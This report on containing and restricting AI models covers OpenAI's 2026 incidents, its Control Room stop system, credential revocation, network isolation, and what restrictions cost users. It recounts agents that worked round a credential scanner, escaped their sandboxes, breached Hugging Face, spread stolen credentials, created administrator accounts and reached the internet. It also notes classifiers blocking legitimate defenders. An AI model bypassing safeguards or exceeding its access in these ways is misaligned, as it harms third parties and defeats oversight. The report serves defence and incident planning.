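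Reviewing commands one at a time can also miss a series of individually acceptable steps that together have an unacceptable result. In one of OpenAI's examples, a scanner blocked the company's long-running model from using a credential. The model got past the scanner in several steps and described what it was doing in its comments to the user.

OpenAI therefore built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects that the model may be bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and decides whether to resume. A pause suits uncertain cases because, after a false alarm, the agent can continue from where it stopped and the user has lost only some time.

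OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model's commands had frozen, and it tried to shut down every program on the machine that it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect. The test could not repeat the original events exactly because the model does not behave the same way each time.

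Letting the user decide whether the agent continues makes sense when the agent is misbehaving and the user wants to know. It offers no protection when the user is misusing the agent, because that user will tell it to continue. In such cases, the provider's staff have to review the session.

### Revoking credentials

Revoking a credential can block an agent from a system without stopping the agent. How quickly the agent loses access depends on how the system checks credentials.

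Some systems look up each credential in a central record whenever someone presents it. If an administrator deletes the record, the next request fails. But looking up every credential would slow down a busy system, which may handle thousands of requests a second. Many systems therefore use credentials that a service can check without contacting the issuer. The issuer writes into the credential what its holder may do and when it expires, then adds a digital signature. The service verifies the signature and the expiry time.

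The drawback is that the service will keep accepting a revoked credential until it expires, unless the service also checks a list of revoked credentials. If credentials last an hour and an administrator revokes one at a random moment, it will work for another 30 minutes on average, which is enough time for 80 actions at the July rate. A lifetime of five minutes reduces the average to about seven actions, but every program then has to renew its credential 12 times as often, and a fault at the issuer will soon lock them all out.

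Some credentials are long-lived. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's internal services issued agents with credentials that were valid for a year. If an administrator had removed an agent's right to renew its credential without also making the service reject it, the agent could have kept using that credential until July 2027.

Responders also have to know which credentials an agent holds. The July agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with agents working on other tests. Revoking the agent's own credentials, for whichever agent found them, would have left the other agents with access. OpenAI could not revoke the users' credentials because Hugging Face had issued them.

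An agent with administrator access may be able to create new accounts faster than responders can remove them. OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, but agents could still generate new administrator credentials for the same service. Responders then have to replace the key that the service uses to sign credentials, which invalidates every credential signed with the old key, including those of legitimate users.

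### Cutting the network

An agent's commands reach other systems over a network, so responders can also disconnect the machine that runs them. They can do this without knowing what the agent is trying to do or which credentials it has. The agent's files remain on the machine, where investigators can examine them. On 20 July, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing connections from the part of its research systems where the tests ran.

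Responders have to close every route the agent could use, including indirect ones. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from the internet before both the July and September incidents, but in each case an agent found a gap. The company has since added two independent layers of network restrictions for high-risk work, so if one has a gap, the other may still block the connection. It has also added controls that should prevent an agent from changing its own restrictions.

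Cutting the network is less useful once an agent has spread to other machines. By 12 July, the agents were running programs on Hugging Face's servers and in an environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Disconnecting OpenAI's sandbox then would have kept the agents from sending new instructions but would not have ended the programs they had already started.

### The stop that failed in September

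After the July incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity to test whether the new system would have caught it. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even if responders had taken as long to act as they did on 19 July, they would have acted about a day before the breach.

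The replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring in response to this incident. It also could not show how staff would have responded. In June, staff had received an alert, connected it to the tests and let the tests continue.

On 20 September, OpenAI was training a research model that had to identify the author of a blog post using only stored copies of web pages. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that the model found a way to reach the live internet and sent at least 20 queries to another organisation's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France.

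The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The training run should also have stopped automatically, but it did not. 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026) reports confusion within the team about whether the run had ended. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

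Stopping the run took about ten times as long as detecting the problem. OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause a run if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Even under that rule, the run should have ended two hours earlier. The reviewer responded quickly, but this helped little while the team was unsure whether the automatic stop had worked. Responders need a way to confirm a stop without relying on the system that performs it, such as checking whether the model is still producing text tokens for that run.

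OpenAI later found other gaps in its monitoring. It had given too low a priority to some of the model's earlier attempts to reach outside services. Another system, which should have detected the unusual network activity, did not cover this training environment.

The known harm was small, but the incident undermined OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the work was safe enough to do. The argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the company paused all training, testing and other use in which its most capable models used tools. It planned to resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, but said it would not continue training the model involved.

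### Control Room

On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research models, called Control Room. It works by refusing further model output. An agent cannot choose its next command without output from the model, so this breaks the loop, whichever tools and credentials the agent has. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training run or a test. The job's program registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an identifier.
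2. When the program needs output from a model, it sends the identifier with its request to the inference engine.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to run.
4. If it does, the engine runs the model and returns the output.
5. When a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. At the next check, Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses the request.

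*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check at the inference engine because its research programs vary too much and change too often to be a reliable place for safety controls. The engines have fewer and more uniform code paths. The check also works when a job's program ignores the stop and keeps sending requests, because the engine keeps refusing them.

A stop can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI attributes the delay to stored permissions, which let an engine answer requests without checking each one. If a job sends 100 requests a second and the engine stores its permission for 35 seconds, one check covers 3,500 requests. But if someone stops the job just after a check, the engine keeps answering until the stored permission expires. Signed credentials involve the same compromise between speed and control. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

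Control Room is fail-closed, so if the service breaks down, the engines refuse all requests. When the September stop failed, by contrast, the run continued. With a fail-closed design, however, one fault can halt every research job that depends on it, including harmless ones. OpenAI can accept this more easily for research than for a service that hospitals or emergency services use. Control Room does not cover the models that OpenAI serves to customers, which OpenAI can already take offline with other systems.

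Refusing output does not undo what an agent has already done. It also does not necessarily stop code that is already running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. If an agent has started a program that deletes old files one by one, the program can keep running after the model's output is refused because it no longer depends on the model. Responders have to find and end it separately.

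Each identifier covers one job, which could be a problem when agents cooperate. The July agents came from several test runs and shared what they found. Stopping one run would have left the others able to use the same credentials. OpenAI said in its August technical report that it was developing tools to stop jobs in groups, such as all jobs that use a certain type of agent or work on a certain test.

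### 35 seconds and two and a half hours

The table shows how many actions an agent could take before it stopped. One column uses the July average of 160 an hour. The other uses three a second, because Anthropic saw several requests per second at the busiest moments of the 2025 espionage campaign.

| Delay | Actions at 160 an hour | Actions at 3 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (Control Room's maximum) | 1 or 2 | 105 |
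| 15 minutes (September, to the alert) | 40 | 2,700 |
| 2.5 hours (September, from the alert to the stop) | 400 | 27,000 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes (19 July, from the alert to the first stops) | About 890 | About 60,000 |

At the average rate, Control Room would reduce the number of actions an agent takes after a decision to stop it from about 400 to one or two. Shortening its 35-second delay further would make little difference, because the agent would still take 40 actions in the 15 minutes needed to detect the problem. The 35 seconds also exclude the time people spend deciding whether to stop the job. Raising the alert one minute earlier would prevent more actions than eliminating Control Room's delay.

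During a burst, the remaining delay matters much more. An agent that sends 105 commands in 35 seconds could delete a large number of files or send messages to everyone in a small company. An agent is unlikely to keep up three actions a second for hours, so the larger figures in that column are upper limits.

The average rate of actions also doesn't show how important some actions are. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's production servers for the first time. By 05:04, credentials from Hugging Face were available to the other agents. At their average rate, the agents would have taken only about 70 actions in those 26 minutes. If an alert had come at the moment of the breach, a stop within 35 seconds could have prevented the credentials from spreading, but a stop two and a half hours later would have been far too slow.

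### Agents on other people's machines

Control Room depends on OpenAI running the inference engine, so it could not stop an agent that someone else runs on a copy of the weights. The owners of the systems the agent is using would have to contain it.

Hugging Face was in a similar position in July. OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but it did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended, so Hugging Face had to respond without knowing which model was involved. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, removed their access to its systems and rebuilt the affected machines. It also revoked the affected credentials and tightened its rules on what could run on its servers.

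When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials OpenAI had found while investigating, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Willison (2026) notes that this was how OpenAI discovered its models were responsible. Hugging Face had withdrawn the agents' access without any information from OpenAI.

Blocking the agents' internet addresses would probably not have been enough. Hugging Face described an attack that came from many short-lived sandboxes, so the agents might have stopped using an address before the block took effect. Revoking credentials was a better option because the agents could use the same ones from any machine.

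A target usually cannot see the agent's record, so it has to work out from its own logs which credentials the agent read. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It had to run an open-weight model because commercial ones refused to help. Because logs can be incomplete, it also began to replace credentials even where it had no evidence that the agents had taken them, and advised its users to do the same.

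If responders issue new credentials to a machine that an agent still controls, the agent can read those too. They should cut off or rebuild the machine before issuing new ones, and revoke the old credentials in the meantime.

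## What restrictions cost users, defenders and developers

Most of these measures also restrict people who did nothing wrong. The best measurements of what those people lose come from 2023, when Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks and the service also had several accidental outages.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month after OpenAI responded. The ban was sudden and applied to only one country, so economists could compare Italians with people elsewhere who still had access.

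Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, examined the work of more than 36,000 GitHub programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, stopping at the Easter holiday. To estimate the ban's effect, they used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. For example, if the share of programmers active on a given day rose by one percentage point in Italy and by two elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of one percentage point.

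The ban had no clear effect on programmers' overall output, but it changed output for some groups and tasks. In the table, closing an issue means resolving a reported bug or request.

| Group | Chance of producing any output on a given day | Chance of closing an issue on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| All programmers | No clear change | Down 0.45 points (average 1.4%) |
| Less experienced | Up 1.9 points (average 23%) | No clear change |
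| More experienced | No clear change | Down 0.8 points (average 2.0%) |

The less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The improvement peaked two days after the ban and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that the chatbot had been giving them faulty code that took a long time to fix. They cite a study in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. ChatGPT may also just have distracted the programmers.

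An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a very different result. It found that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. That figure came from a smaller sample, covered only programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and measured only how often they released a finished version of their software. The other measures of output showed no significant fall. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced this version, so the 50% figure is poor evidence of how much a ban reduces output.

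Italians began looking for ways around the ban within days. Use of the anonymity network Tor jumped, as did Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, which probably limited their use. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard without any workaround. The study therefore measures the loss of one chatbot, which some people kept using.

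The effects of losing access are easier to see over a longer period. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT to four weeks after it. When Italians lost access, their output, measured by new projects and changes to code, fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6% more.

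Bonabi and colleagues found that novices lost the most output, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that novices produced more. Both results could be right. A beginner who no longer has to fix a chatbot's mistakes may finish more work at first, but later get stuck on a problem the chatbot could have explained. But the studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output, so their lengths may not fully explain the difference.

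Investors also seem to have expected the ban to hurt businesses. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares of less exposed ones. The effect was larger for smaller and newer companies. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so part of the gap may have come from fear that the ban would last or that others would follow.

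### What outages can show

Accidental outages are also useful to researchers because nobody chooses when they happen. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by three researchers at Singapore Management University, who found eight major ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted between 18 minutes and four hours, and share trading during them was about 10% below average.

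Trading did not fall noticeably until about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of information rather than to place trades. The fall was larger for companies that had published news that day, and among professional investors than among members of the public. Xiaoxue He estimated in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* that the public's trading volume also fell, by 5.6%, during outages.

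These results show that people were relying on ChatGPT, but not how much the outages cost them. An investor who waits two hours may make the same trade at a similar price or avoid a bad one.

It is also hard to estimate the losses from a long interruption by studying short ones, because daily losses change as the interruption continues. Suppose a programmer uses a model for two hours each working day. If the model fails for two hours one morning, the programmer can do other tasks first and may lose nothing. If it is unavailable for 19 days, the other tasks soon run out and deadlines pass, which increases the daily losses. But the programmer also has time to learn another model, which reduces them.

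These figures are also all from 2023, when models could do much less of a person's work. Fable 5, suspended in June 2026, scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Someone who hands a model whole tasks loses more when access is restricted than someone who asks it occasional questions.

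We have no comparable measurement of how much the suspension of Fable 5 harmed its users. The method used for Italy would not work well because Anthropic disabled the model in every country on the same night, leaving no unaffected country for comparison. The model had also been public for only three days, too short a time to establish how much people normally achieved with it. Researchers could compare heavy users of Fable 5 with people who used other models, but those groups probably differed in other ways too.

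### Broken products and second suppliers

The first effect of the June suspension on downstream customers was an error message directing them to Claude Opus 4.8. Programs that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5 were receiving it by 9:59 p.m. on 12 June, less than five hours after the government's letter arrived, according to aicentral's *Grounded*. The automatic fallback for flagged requests did not apply, so customers had to switch models themselves. A product whose developers had not planned for this would stop working until someone changed its settings.

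Finding those settings can take a while. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every tool that might call the suspended models, including sales platforms and programming tools from other suppliers. Some software automatically adopts the newest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. The firm also suggested recording when access ended and which model took over.

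A company can change the model's name in its program in minutes, but it may need another review before it can use the new model. Greenberg Traurig listed promises to customers, rules on handling data, testing procedures and industry regulations as possible reasons for such a review. A bank that has spent weeks testing a product on one model may have to repeat some of those tests on the new one.

Such tests are worth doing because a slightly weaker model can make a product much less reliable. Suppose an agent has to get ten steps right to complete a task. If the original model succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes about 90% of tasks. If the fallback succeeds 97% of the time, it completes about 74%.

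Some customers have concluded they need a second supplier. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* noted that European and Asia-Pacific businesses had no recourse during the 19 days, and quoted Alex Szabo, founder of TeakCharge, who advised companies to "plan a second model into the contract". A second supplier protects against losing a whole provider, which a fallback to another Claude model does not. But the customer has to keep its product working on both models and retest it whenever either changes.

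Contracts can also make restrictions easier for the provider. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers use contracts and clear expectations to establish in advance that they may restrict a model during an incident. This gives customers a reason to prepare and makes them less likely to have a legal claim when the restriction comes. A customer's product can still stop working during the restriction, even if the contract settles who pays for the interruption.

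### When lives depend on a model

Restrictions do the most harm where a model supports a critical service. An ambulance control room might take 1,000 calls a day and use a model to write up each one. If staff need an extra 30 seconds per call without the model, losing it adds more than eight hours of work a day. The control room can cope if it has spare staff, but callers may have to wait if it cut staff after adopting the model.

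O'Brien and colleagues want providers to work out fallbacks with such customers before an incident. In their hourly cap scenario, the provider also contacts critical customers not yet on its exempt list to discuss moving them to different systems. The control room's fallback might be another model or a paper form, but staff can use the form quickly only if they have practised with it.

But a provider cannot always grant exemptions. In June, an order forced Anthropic to cut off Mythos 5's users too, although they were mainly organisations that manage critical infrastructure. They had been using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, so two weeks without it delayed repairs but did not directly shut down power or water. The same order would have been far more dangerous if a hospital had been using the model to monitor patients.

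### Defenders whom safeguards block

Restrictions on what a model will do can also hinder people responding to an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's responders tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attackers' activity. They had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards could not distinguish responders from attackers.

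This kind of false positive is particularly difficult because the classifiers correctly flagged the material as dangerous, but its purpose was harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags very few requests overall could still block nearly everything an incident responder needs to send.

The help was valuable because the log held 17,000 events, which would take one person about 142 hours to read at 30 seconds each. The responders instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost to the refusals.

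Hugging Face pointed out that usage policies bound its own responders but not the attacker. The company said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models and was sharing its experience with the providers.

One remedy is for providers to relax their safeguards for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI now offers such access in tiers under the name Daybreak. This grew out of an earlier plan, reported by TechInformed, to give vetted cyber-defence customers different levels of access to stronger capabilities. In an April 2026 cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argued for widening trusted defenders' access to such tools, partly because it did not expect advanced hacking abilities to stay with a few American companies for long.

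Vetted access would have suited Hugging Face, because the provider could have considered who was asking as well as what the requests contained. But an organisation has to apply before it is attacked, and approval can be tied to one person, project or internet address. During an incident, responders may be working from replacement machines or have called in an outside firm, as Hugging Face did, and that firm would need its own approval.

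The provider can also withdraw vetted access just when defenders need it. Anthropic's partners had passed its checks and still lost Mythos 5 in June. In August, some researchers reported that OpenAI had revoked their limited access to its programme for vetted cyber defenders, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. SentiSense is a news aggregator and therefore a weak source. Looser vetting would let in more small organisations and volunteers, but it would make it easier for attackers to pose as defenders.

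Hugging Face advises organisations to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. A provider then cannot refuse their requests or withdraw the model, and sensitive logs stay within the organisation. The machines running the model should be separate from the rest of the network, because attackers who have taken over the network could otherwise interfere with the analysis or read the results.

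Cost is the main drawback of running an open model on one's own hardware. Hugging Face, an AI company, has suitable hardware and staff who know how to use it. One reader of its disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for organisations that have neither. Another replied that four Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, could run GLM-5.2 at a reasonable price. Even so, someone has to maintain the system between incidents and check that it still works. Attackers can download the same weights, so an open model that is very good at helping defenders may also help attackers.

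### What monitoring and pauses cost OpenAI

Developers also bear costs when they restrict models during research. After the July intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of job separately to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company did not quantify the cost.

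One burden on developers is the computing power needed to monitor their models. A small detector examines a model's internal activity at every text token the model produces. If it finds something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning over the whole session. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used for the monitored work, although the share varies a lot between jobs.

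Monitoring adds about 20% to the chips needed to run a model, so a job that uses 1,000 chips needs about 200 more. A company with no spare chips would have to split the original 1,000 between the job and monitoring, leaving about 833 for the job, a cut of 17%. The 20% figure covers only inference, the work of running the model, and excludes the calculations that update the model's weights during training.

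OpenAI did not say what share of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it monitored half, the 20% overhead would be about 10% of its total computing. The company said it would not pass the cost on to customers. It does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so until then the monitoring adds to its losses.

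OpenAI's two-week training pause in August disrupted less work than a complete stop would have. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release, while other research and work on customer products continued. Some of the idle chips could presumably do other work. But the largest planned run remained on hold after the two weeks, so future models were delayed for longer than the pause itself.

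Some of the delay affected safety research. Many training and testing jobs that used OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which limited the harm, but researchers still could not study the model in those jobs until the move was complete.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company began releasing Astra to customers about a month later. The release might have come earlier without the slowdown, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

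The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work because it stopped both training and all tool use for the company's most capable models. In its statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI tied the pause to a condition, not a date, so researchers could not plan around it.

OpenAI also planned to replace the model involved with one from a new training run, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Researchers keep what they learned from the abandoned run, but much of the computing power used for it is wasted. The company was starting a review of its agents' past activity that it expected to take several months. It had also notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that had got past security controls or otherwise affected their systems.

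### Dependence, competition and the decision to restrict

O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2023 that these costs could make a company reluctant to restrict a model even when it should. As more businesses build on a model, an interruption hurts more of them, so the provider risks damage to its reputation, lost income and legal claims. Customers can also leave for a competitor. A company that withdraws a model as a precaution may fall behind rivals that care less about safety, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to act first.

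A provider can make a choice that is sensible for itself and bad for everyone else. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that leaving a faulty model running for another day would cause $50 million of harm, and the provider would have to pay for $5 million of it. Shutting the model down would cost the provider and its customers $10 million each. The shutdown is worthwhile overall because it prevents $50 million of harm at a total cost of $20 million. But the provider would spend $10 million to avoid paying $5 million, so on financial grounds it leaves the model on.

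Competition makes the provider's choice even worse. If some customers leave for good, the shutdown might cost the provider $30 million instead of $10 million. Much of the extra $20 million goes to a rival, so society as a whole doesn't lose it, but the provider still has to count it as a loss.

The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for the competitive part of the argument. OpenAI slowed its training in August, just after Anthropic said its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, which could have made a delay especially unwelcome. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said getting AI safety right was "more important than any company's momentum". Competition therefore did not prevent the pause, but Altman also said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause affected later ones.

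Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported in early September that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The two leading American companies had both accepted delays within a few weeks of each other, although no law required them to.

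But these were pauses in research, and customers kept the models they were already using, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether a company would switch off a product that thousands of businesses depend on. The suspension of Fable 5 does not settle this either, because it was not voluntary and the model was three days old, so few businesses had had time to depend on it.

The suspension seems to have cost Anthropic little money. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, updated its financial model of the company a few days after the order. Its central forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, because Anthropic's other models were still available and its fast-growing programming product, Claude Code, ran on them. But FutureSearch saw more risk. It lowered its estimate of the chance of a share sale by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and the low end of its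 range for the company's value from $750 billion to $627 billion. It reversed most of these changes after the government lifted the order.

That is a forecast, and nobody can check what Anthropic would have earned without the suspension. Its revenue growth did slow to 45% in the third quarter, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI. The suspension ended on the first day of that quarter, so only its lingering effects could have affected the quarter's figures. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar government actions could seriously damage its reputation with customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

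A provider loses less money by restricting a model if it has others to sell. A customer who moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 still pays Anthropic, whereas a customer of a company with only one model has to go elsewhere. A good fallback therefore protects the provider's income as well as the customer's product. It helps less if the fault affects all the provider's models, or if customers decide the provider itself is unreliable.

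Anthropic may also have lost some customers over a less visible safeguard. The company stores Fable 5 users' data for 30 days so that staff can investigate jailbreaks, and it acknowledged in June that this carried "real costs for us with customers". Thezvi lists the storage rule among the company's difficulties in the third quarter. Unlike a shutdown, the rule puts off privacy-conscious customers even when there is no incident.

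Fear of a forced shutdown could also make companies more cautious about releasing models. Fortune (2026) suggested in June that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. Fortune also suggested that foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries. This could reduce safety if the new suppliers had weaker safeguards. American providers would also no longer be able to restrict those customers' use during an incident.

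O'Brien and colleagues proposed that companies and governments agree on a common approach, so that a cautious company does not lose out to its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging governments to help build tools for slowing automated AI development. However, thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's August pause looked genuine, but told Axios that its length and strength would depend partly on market pressure.

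## Deciding when to restrict, how far, and when to restore access

A provider usually has to choose a restriction before it knows whether the incident is real. It can still compare the harm that a measure would probably prevent with the harm it would cause, including to customers.

### A simple decision rule

Let p be the probability that the incident is real, H the harm it does per hour if it is real, e the share of that harm a restriction would prevent, and C the restriction's cost per hour. The restriction is worth imposing when:

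p × H × e > C

Suppose a provider suspects that attackers are misusing a model and estimates the harm at $1 million an hour. Switching off one function would prevent 60% of the harm and cost $50,000 an hour. Withdrawing the model would prevent all of the harm and cost $150,000 an hour. The table shows each measure's expected hourly benefit, minus its cost.

| Chance that the incident is real | Switch off one function | Withdraw the model |
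|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$20,000 | −$100,000 |
| 20% | $70,000 | $50,000 |
| 80% | $430,000 | $650,000 |

Withdrawal prevents another 40% of the harm for another $100,000 an hour, so it becomes the better choice once p exceeds 25%. Below about 8%, neither measure is worth its cost. The provider therefore only needs to know whether p is below 8%, between 8% and 25%, or above 25%.

The narrow measure is also useful while the provider investigates. If p is 20% and investigators need two hours to determine whether the incident is real, the expected loss over those two hours is $400,000 if the provider does nothing, $300,000 if it withdraws the model and $260,000 if it switches off the function. If the incident is real, the provider can then withdraw the model.

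Harm depends on who is affected as well as on the number of bad answers. Microsoft points out that inaccurate medical guidance is a very different risk from inaccurate trivia, even if the same model produces both.

### What the rule leaves out

Irreversible harm is the most serious omission when a provider compares the hourly harm from an incident with the hourly harm from a restriction. A provider can lift a mistaken restriction within the hour, but nobody can undo a death or take back a dangerous answer that has already spread. Such harm also doesn't occur at a steady hourly rate, so the provider has to compare the total risk until the problem is fixed with the total harm from the restriction.

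Suppose there is a 1% chance that, within the next day, an attacker will get information that leads to a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, while withdrawing the model for a day costs $3.6 million. Withdrawal is worthwhile even though the alarm is probably false.

But in that example the rule justifies withdrawal at any probability above about 1 in 2,800, and nobody reading a first alert can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the imagined disaster is large enough, the rule can justify almost any restriction with hardly any evidence.

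Past alerts can help estimate how likely a new one is to be real. If ten of the last 100 similar alerts were real, 10% is a reasonable starting estimate. A new kind of failure has no such record. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a cautious approach to a related problem. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, it sometimes treated the model as though it had, even without direct evidence.

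The other quantities are uncertain too. A restriction prevents less harm than expected if attackers move to another model, and the losses it causes each hour can grow as customers' deadlines approach. The rule also adds up everyone's losses without regard to who bears them, so a small inconvenience to a million people could outweigh one hospital losing a model it depends on.

### Automatic triggers and default pauses

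Software can impose a restriction as soon as a measurement passes a set threshold, or a person can decide to impose one. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers when a failure spreads quickly, or when a company wants to be sure it keeps to limits it has promised. They note that nuclear reactors, financial markets and lifts have emergency shutdowns. They also want people to be able to impose restrictions, because monitoring can miss a problem and some decisions need careful thought.

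In one hypothetical scenario, attackers get past a model's filters, and software immediately cuts off the users it has flagged. The security staff then call an emergency meeting, where the participants decide to withdraw the model from everyone.

The earlier figures support this division of work. Suppose one alert in ten is real and people need an hour to judge each one. Automatically switching off the function for that hour prevents $60,000 of expected harm and costs $50,000, so it is barely worthwhile. Automatic withdrawal prevents $100,000 of expected harm but costs $150,000, so people should make that decision. If only one alert in 20 is real, the provider should automate neither, but it can automate more as its alerts become more accurate.

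An automatic trigger can also help an attacker. Someone who learns the limit can stay just below it, or exceed it on purpose to shut out everyone else.

A default pause is a compromise in which people decide whether to stop, but within a time limit. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary in its research, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June 2026, before this rule, OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

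Pausing by default when an alert is unresolved after half an hour suits research, because it cuts off no customers. If pausing a test for an hour costs $5,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm if the alert is real, the pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real alert exceeds 0.5%. The same default on a public model would interrupt every customer's work.

OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes between the first sign of trouble and the alert, and another 30 before anyone has to pause the agent. An agent could therefore act for an hour, which is enough time for 160 actions at the average speed of the July agents. OpenAI's later system, Control Room, makes it faster to stop an agent once someone has decided to, but it doesn't speed up that decision. The rule also gives researchers a reason to call an alert false, since a pause delays their own work. Somebody else should review those judgments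 afterwards.

### Containing first and investigating in parallel

In a post on its security blog, Microsoft advises responders to stop the harm before they know how far the problem extends. They might disable a feature, apply a filter or throttle access while they investigate.

Microsoft's timetable allows an hour for the first containment, a day for widening it, and days or weeks for the repair. Widening it requires automated analysis because there may be thousands of related cases. Lists of blocked inputs belong to the first two stages because attackers soon find wording that is not on the list. Microsoft wants each stage to have an owner and written conditions for starting and finishing, so that an emergency block does not become the permanent repair.

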